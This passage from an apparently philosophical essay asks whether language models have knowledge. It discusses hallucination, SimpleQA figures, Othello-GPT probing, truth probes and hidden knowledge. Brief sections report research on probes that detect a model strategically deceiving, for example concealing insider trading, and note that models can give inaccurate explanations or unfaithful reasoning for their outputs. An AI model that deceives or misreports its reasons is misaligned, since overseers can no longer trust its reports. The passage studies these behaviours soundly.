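A different objection concerns justification. A language model can invent a book, give it a plausible author and date, and describe it as confidently as a real one. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that we should call ChatGPT's output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for truth. According to this objection, if the model would have said "Hiroshima" just as smoothly, its answering "Okayama" doesn't show that it has good reason to believe that answer.

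Cappelen and Dever reply that people do all of this too. Children make things up and refuse to defend what they say, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever call it the performance–existence fallacy to infer from poor performance that something has no mind. To illustrate, they imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

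This is a good answer to someone who denies that models have any beliefs, but it doesn't answer the objection about justification. A child who often makes things up has a mind, but we wouldn't say she knows there is a fox in the garden just because she says so and happens to be right. Cappelen and Dever answer that objection separately, by holding that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. The natural candidate for this evidence is the text the models learned from. A model usually can't say which text that was, but people forget their sources too. Albert could not remember learning the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, and few adults remember how they learned that Paris is the capital of France.

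The strength of the objection depends partly on how often models are wrong. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that people chose because earlier models often answered them incorrectly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

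When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right only about 24% of the time (24 ÷ 99), while GPT-5-thinking-mini was right about 46% of the time (22 ÷ 48). Neither model is reliable enough to know the answers to questions like these. But both were small models working without a search engine, and the questions were deliberately hard. The generality problem arises again here, because a model that does badly on such questions may still be reliable about famous gardens.

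GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% of the whole set right. A model as accurate as o4-mini that declined 52% at random would have got only about 12% right, so GPT-5-thinking-mini was probably more likely to decline questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that something in the model distinguishes, imperfectly, between what it can answer and what it can't, and that a fluent style can hide this difference.

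Whether models are indifferent to truth also depends on their training. Lederman and Mahowald report a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that feedback from human trainers gives a model a standard directed at the truth. If so, a model that answers falsely fails to do what it was trained to do. But trainers can reward only what seems true to them, so a model trained this way might acquire the function of convincing people instead of being right. The two functions would usually lead to the same answers, except where people are easily fooled.

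### Systems that see, search and act

Several of these arguments assume that the system only reads and writes text. *Language writ large* says that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words to things in the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, partly because it has no perceptual contact with what speakers are talking about.

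Even for a text-only model, this conclusion is doubtful. No living person has met Shakespeare, but people can refer to him because their use of his name goes back to him through other speakers. Lederman and Mahowald cite Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who think whether a model can refer to Shakespeare depends on whether it belongs to our speech community.

Many current systems also accept images. Suppose one copy of such a model runs in the world where Okayama Castle is standing and another in the world where it has just burned down, and each receives a picture from a camera at the site. Their inputs now differ, so their answers should too. The model in the first world is connected to the castle in a way that doesn't depend on anyone having written about it. A sensorimotor theorist would say that receiving pictures is not yet perceiving, because the model doesn't control the camera. That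 objection is weaker for robots. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model that takes in images and instructions and produces a robot's movements, so the images it receives next depend partly on the movements it produces.

Search tools affect the objection about justification, because a model that opens the garden's official page before answering has a source that it can quote and its user can check. The model may still misread the page or choose a bad one, but people also fail to know things in these ways. We can infer little about a system that looks things up from the figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini.

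Goddu and colleagues' argument is hardest to defend for systems that work on long tasks. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run programs. If a test fails, the agent can change one line and run the test again to see whether that line was the cause. The observer of the coloured lights never intervened in this way. Goddu and colleagues describe language models as doing nothing at all, which is less plausible for this system. They could still say that it performs our tasks and not its own, and they might add that it has nothing to lose, whereas a living thing has to find food and avoid injury. Adding a camera or a robot arm doesn't answer that objection, or the objection that knowledge requires consciousness. But anyone who objects that the agent has nothing to lose still needs to explain why it must care about its own survival to know which line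 was faulty, when it found that line itself.

The change to tools and agents also makes it less clear what has the knowledge. Suppose a travel agent's system consists of a language model and a file of notes. The model writes "guest arrives on Tuesday" in the file, and later reads the note and books a taxi for Tuesday. If someone deletes the file, the model's weights don't change, but it can no longer give the arrival date. While the file existed, the best candidate for knowing the date was the model and the file together, much as the delivery company's knowledge of an address depended on both its staff and its records.

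## How a model can be tested for knowledge

Fierro and colleagues collected five definitions of knowledge and worked out a way to test a language model for each. They tried three of the tests on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the statement "Platypuses are mammals".

| Knowledge is | Philosopher they cite | How to test for it | Platypus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits everything else believed | Crispin Sartwell | Check that the model is confident of the statement and what follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | Fail |
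| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | Check confidence, then trace the answer to training text that states it or to sound reasoning | Pass |
| A basic state with no simpler parts | Timothy Williamson | Look for the statement in the model's "knowledge bank" | Not tried |
| Belief that comes from aiming at the truth | Linda Zagzebski | Show that the answer came from sources the model can tell are reliable | Not tried |
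| Belief that leads to correct predictions | J. L. Austin | Check confidence in the relevant consequences only, and allow some errors | Pass |

The model said that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but when asked whether mammals lay eggs, it said no. It contradicted itself, so it failed Sartwell's test. It passed the justification test by explaining, step by step, that platypuses have fur and produce milk. It passed Austin's test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and so rarely leads to a wrong prediction.

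Failing the model on Sartwell's test seems harsh, because "mammals do not lay eggs" may be a generalisation like "dogs have four legs", which people say without denying that some dogs have three. The model's step-by-step explanation also included the fact that some mammals lay eggs. Asking whether *any* mammal lays eggs would have been fairer.

The test for Williamson's definition is the weakest of the five. It relies on a "knowledge bank", but Williamson doesn't claim that knowledge is kept in a store. He also holds that knowing is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. If the bank is just whatever the model outputs, the model would know falsehoods, which his definition rules out. Fierro and colleagues advise researchers to use the other definitions.

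Most of these tests also need a measure of confidence, which is hard to get because a model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to facts. Suppose a model is asked where a garden is, and it gives a probability of 0.5 to starting its answer with "Okayama" and 0.4 to starting with "The". The second answer might continue "The garden is in Okayama", so 0.5 is not the model's confidence that the garden is there. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that asking a model how confident it is, or counting how often it repeats an answer, is also unreliable.

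### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents read about a scientist who establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then said how much they agreed with an informal version of each definition.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
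| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models have knowledge now, and 54% said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

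Fierro and colleagues recruited a small sample through mailing lists and their own contacts. The 34% of computer scientists who said yes were about 13 people. The informal definition of true belief left out Sartwell's demand for consistency, and the word "useful" in Austin's may have put some people off. Opinions may also have changed since 2024, as the models have. The survey is still decent evidence that the two professions use "know" differently, though it can't show whether models know anything.

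### Changing the details of a question

A model may answer correctly because certain words often occur together, without understanding the concepts. To tell these cases apart, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2025) uses test items in which the people, objects and places can be swapped. The 4,374 items cover 11 areas, such as helping, deceiving, and left and right. All 20 models tested did worse than people. The models did best on social matters and worst on physical and spatial relations, which fits GPT-4's trouble with the sphere and the cube.

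These were openly available models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The method is still useful, because a model that keeps answering correctly when the details change is more reliable than one that is correct only for a single wording. But the method measures only answers, so it can't show which internal state produced them or whether the same state produced them all.

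### Probes and interventions

Researchers can look inside a language model far more easily than inside a person. For example, the words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". Millière and Buckner use this kind of example to explain how to test whether a model represents the subject as plural.

1. To test the information condition, researchers run many sentences through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes at some layer. They train a probe to tell from these numbers alone whether the subject is singular or plural, then try the probe on new sentences.
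2. To test the use condition, they erase or change the information about number and leave the rest alone. If the model relied on it, the model should now choose the wrong verb more often. Lasri and colleagues found this in 2022.
3. To test for misrepresentation, they look at sentences where the model chose the wrong verb. If the probe reads "plural" for a singular subject, they change the activations until it reads "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, its internal state was probably mistaken about the subject.

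We can apply the third test only if we already have a reason to say that the state is *supposed* to indicate number. As with the frog and the pellet, that reason has to come from the state's function, which a probe cannot detect.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind, which Yildirim and Paul cited, uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

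Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. They gave it a separate token for each square, but no rules or board. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

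They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small network that can do more complicated calculations. For comparison, they trained probes on a network with random weights.

| Probe, at its best layer | Squares misread, random network | Squares misread, trained network |
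|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear result suggests that the trained network carries information about the board. To test whether it uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read a slightly different board, with one square altered. If x is the list of activations and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, each small step of the change is

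x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. They repeated this at every layer from a middle one to the last, because later layers would otherwise restore the original board from unchanged information.

If the altered board has N legal moves, the network's top N predictions should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Those positions can't have appeared in training, so the network was not just repeating what usually came next.

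### Why a linear probe matters

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probe in the original study may have computed the board itself. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from a record of the moves, even if the network never did.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) went a long way towards answering it. The network turned out to code each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. To see why this defeated the first linear probes, let

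- b = +1 if a disc is black and −1 if it is white
- t = +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does
- m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player who moves next and −1 if it doesn't

Let b be the colour of a piece on the Othello board (+1 for black, −1 for white), m be whose piece it is from the point of view of the player about to move (+1 for "mine", −1 for "yours"), and t be whose turn it is (+1 for black, −1 for white). Then b = m × t. A linear probe can read m directly, but it can't multiply m by t to get the colour. A linear probe worked once researchers used it to look for "mine" and "yours", and they could control the network's moves by adding a list of numbers to its activations. This is better evidence that the network had worked out the board than the success of a nonlinear probe, because a linear probe can do much less calculation of its own.

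*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a single-layer network encodes the board, but that only deeper networks use the encoding to predict moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition of a "world model" as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. The single-layer network might meet that definition even though it doesn't use the encoding to predict moves.

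In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, so the original finding was not specific to one network.

### Many local rules

Later work looked at how Othello-GPT calculates the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a neuron, discovered a year earlier, that follows roughly this rule:

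If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

That is often right, because the move at A4 may have trapped the discs at B4 and C4 against one at D4. But the rule as stated doesn't check for a disc at D4, so other parts of the network presumably have to correct it. According to Millière and Buckner, Othello-GPT seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of such local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one compact method.

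*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested a similar model by training it further to output the whole board. The model often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict legal moves does not reward it for telling them apart.

I don't think this is a good reason to deny that Othello-GPT knows where a particular disc is, if it can know anything, since a person can know what change is in her pocket without a tidy method for counting it. But this is a reason to doubt that the network knows the rules of Othello, and to expect mistakes in positions where the local rules conflict.

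The experiment also can't test the network's contact with the world, because a program generated the 20 million games. If Othello-GPT knows something, it is more like knowing the answer to a sum than knowing where Koraku-en is, because the moves and the rules determine the answer. Probing a language model also couldn't show whether Okayama Castle was still standing.

### Four conditions for a belief

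Probing for beliefs is harder than probing for discs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't carry over to language models. We can find out whether a person thinks rain or snow is more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. We can also ask her for the probability x of an event, then pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. She does best on average by announcing the probability she believes. A language model can't collect the money, and it isn't clear that money would motivate it. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models don't plan or act much, which was truer of models in 2024 than it is of today's coding agents.

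Some researchers look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false, and propose four conditions for calling it belief-like. The state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly mark truths as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. Researchers can test this with capital cities but not with free will, where nobody has an agreed answer key.
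- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Koraku-en is in Okayama" as true, it should mark "Koraku-en is not in Okayama" as false, and rewording either sentence should make no difference. It should also handle combinations such as "Koraku-en is in Okayama and Paris is in France".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for gardens, arithmetic and medicine. This condition is partly for our convenience, since we couldn't do much with a code that changed for every subject.
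- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it decides what to output.

Use is the hardest to test because the effect of changing a belief also depends on the model's goal, just as what Mika told people about the garden depended on what she wanted. Changing a subject from singular to plural is easier to test, since researchers know which verb form should follow. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether the model does worse at its task when its beliefs become less accurate, but that requires knowing the task.

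The four conditions are also conditions for belief, not knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the training data, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test. A state could therefore meet all four conditions even if the model had learned a particular fact from a novelist who happened to be right.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes seemed to work well. But their data had no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negations.

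A probe could fail like this if it had learned to detect whether a city and a country go together.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | Yes | No |

Such a probe is always right about the first two statements and wrong about the last two. A probe that was right about 80% of plain statements for this reason would be right about only 20% of their negations, or 50% overall if there were equally many of each.

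Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid using answer keys. They trained a probe to give each statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, since exactly one of the two is true. But a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe would pass this test of coherence almost as well as one that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too.

Later probes have done better than these early ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reported that several models separate true from false statements along two directions. One direction works for all statements, and the other reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on plain statements picks up a mixture of the two, which explains why it fails on negations. Training on both plain and negated statements lets researchers isolate the direction that doesn't reverse.

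In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a related kind of probe on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still thought this was not good enough to rely on as a defence. A probe for deception may also respond to signs that the model is planning to deceive, rather than to whether a statement is true.

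Better probes make it more plausible that models have some general internal mark for truth. These probes measure accuracy and, to some extent, coherence and uniformity. But a probe alone doesn't test whether the model uses this mark, and no set of test sentences can rule out that the probe is detecting some other property that usually goes along with truth.

### When a model says one thing and its internal states indicate another

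A model's output depends on more than what the model represents as true. The model might be playing a character in a story, or giving an answer that human raters would like. Its explanations may also be inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that uses a model to interview job applicants. The model could reject people because of their race but cite their lack of experience, much as the hypnotised man said he was looking for his watch. Millière and Buckner report that even the reasoning a model writes out before answering can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

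This weakens the justification test that Llama-3 passed. Its explanation about fur and milk was mostly sensible, but the test did not show that the explanation had anything to do with why the model called platypuses mammals.

A model can also fail to say something that a probe can find inside it. Gekhman and colleagues studied this in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and gave each answer a score. They then defined the model's knowledge as

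K = the share of pairs (right answer, wrong answer) in which the right answer scores higher

The score could come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it assigns to the answer, or from a probe on its internal activations. On average, K was about 40% higher with the probe's scores. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

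Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. It may not be knowledge by the combined standard of information, use and function, because the model doesn't use the information when it answers. But the model could still use the information for something else, such as judging an answer that someone shows it.

The choice of definition matters in practice. A patient who asks a model about a dose should care whether it reliably gives the right answer, and information the model holds but doesn't give is no help to her. A safety tester who wants to rule out that a model knows how to make a poison should count such hidden information, because further training or a cleverer question might bring it out. If both ask only whether the model "knows", the right answer could be different for each of them, even though the model is the same.

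### Contents and attitudes

David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes that researchers aim to explain models by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. One of the main goals is "thought logging", his term for building a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes over time. According to Millière and Buckner, he allows for "generalized" attitudes that lack some features of human belief and desire, so researchers can pursue the project without first deciding whether models have minds.

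Most current methods are better at finding the content a model represents than the attitude the model takes toward that content. Suppose a probe shows that a model represents Koraku-en as being in Hiroshima. The model might believe this, suppose it for a story, or represent it as something the user believes. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how the model uses the representation. Even showing that the model believes it wouldn't establish knowledge, which also depends on things outside the model.

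Models also have to distinguish what people believe from what is true. Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on this with 13,000 questions in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In one task, a user says that he believes something and asks whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did better when a third person held the false belief.

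A likely explanation is that developers train models to correct users' mistakes, and the models did this when they should have answered the question. That is a fault in a system that a doctor might use to record what a patient believes, though newer models may have overcome it. But the test measures whether a model can apply the *concepts* of belief and knowledge, and a two-year-old can know where her shoes are without being able to apply either concept.
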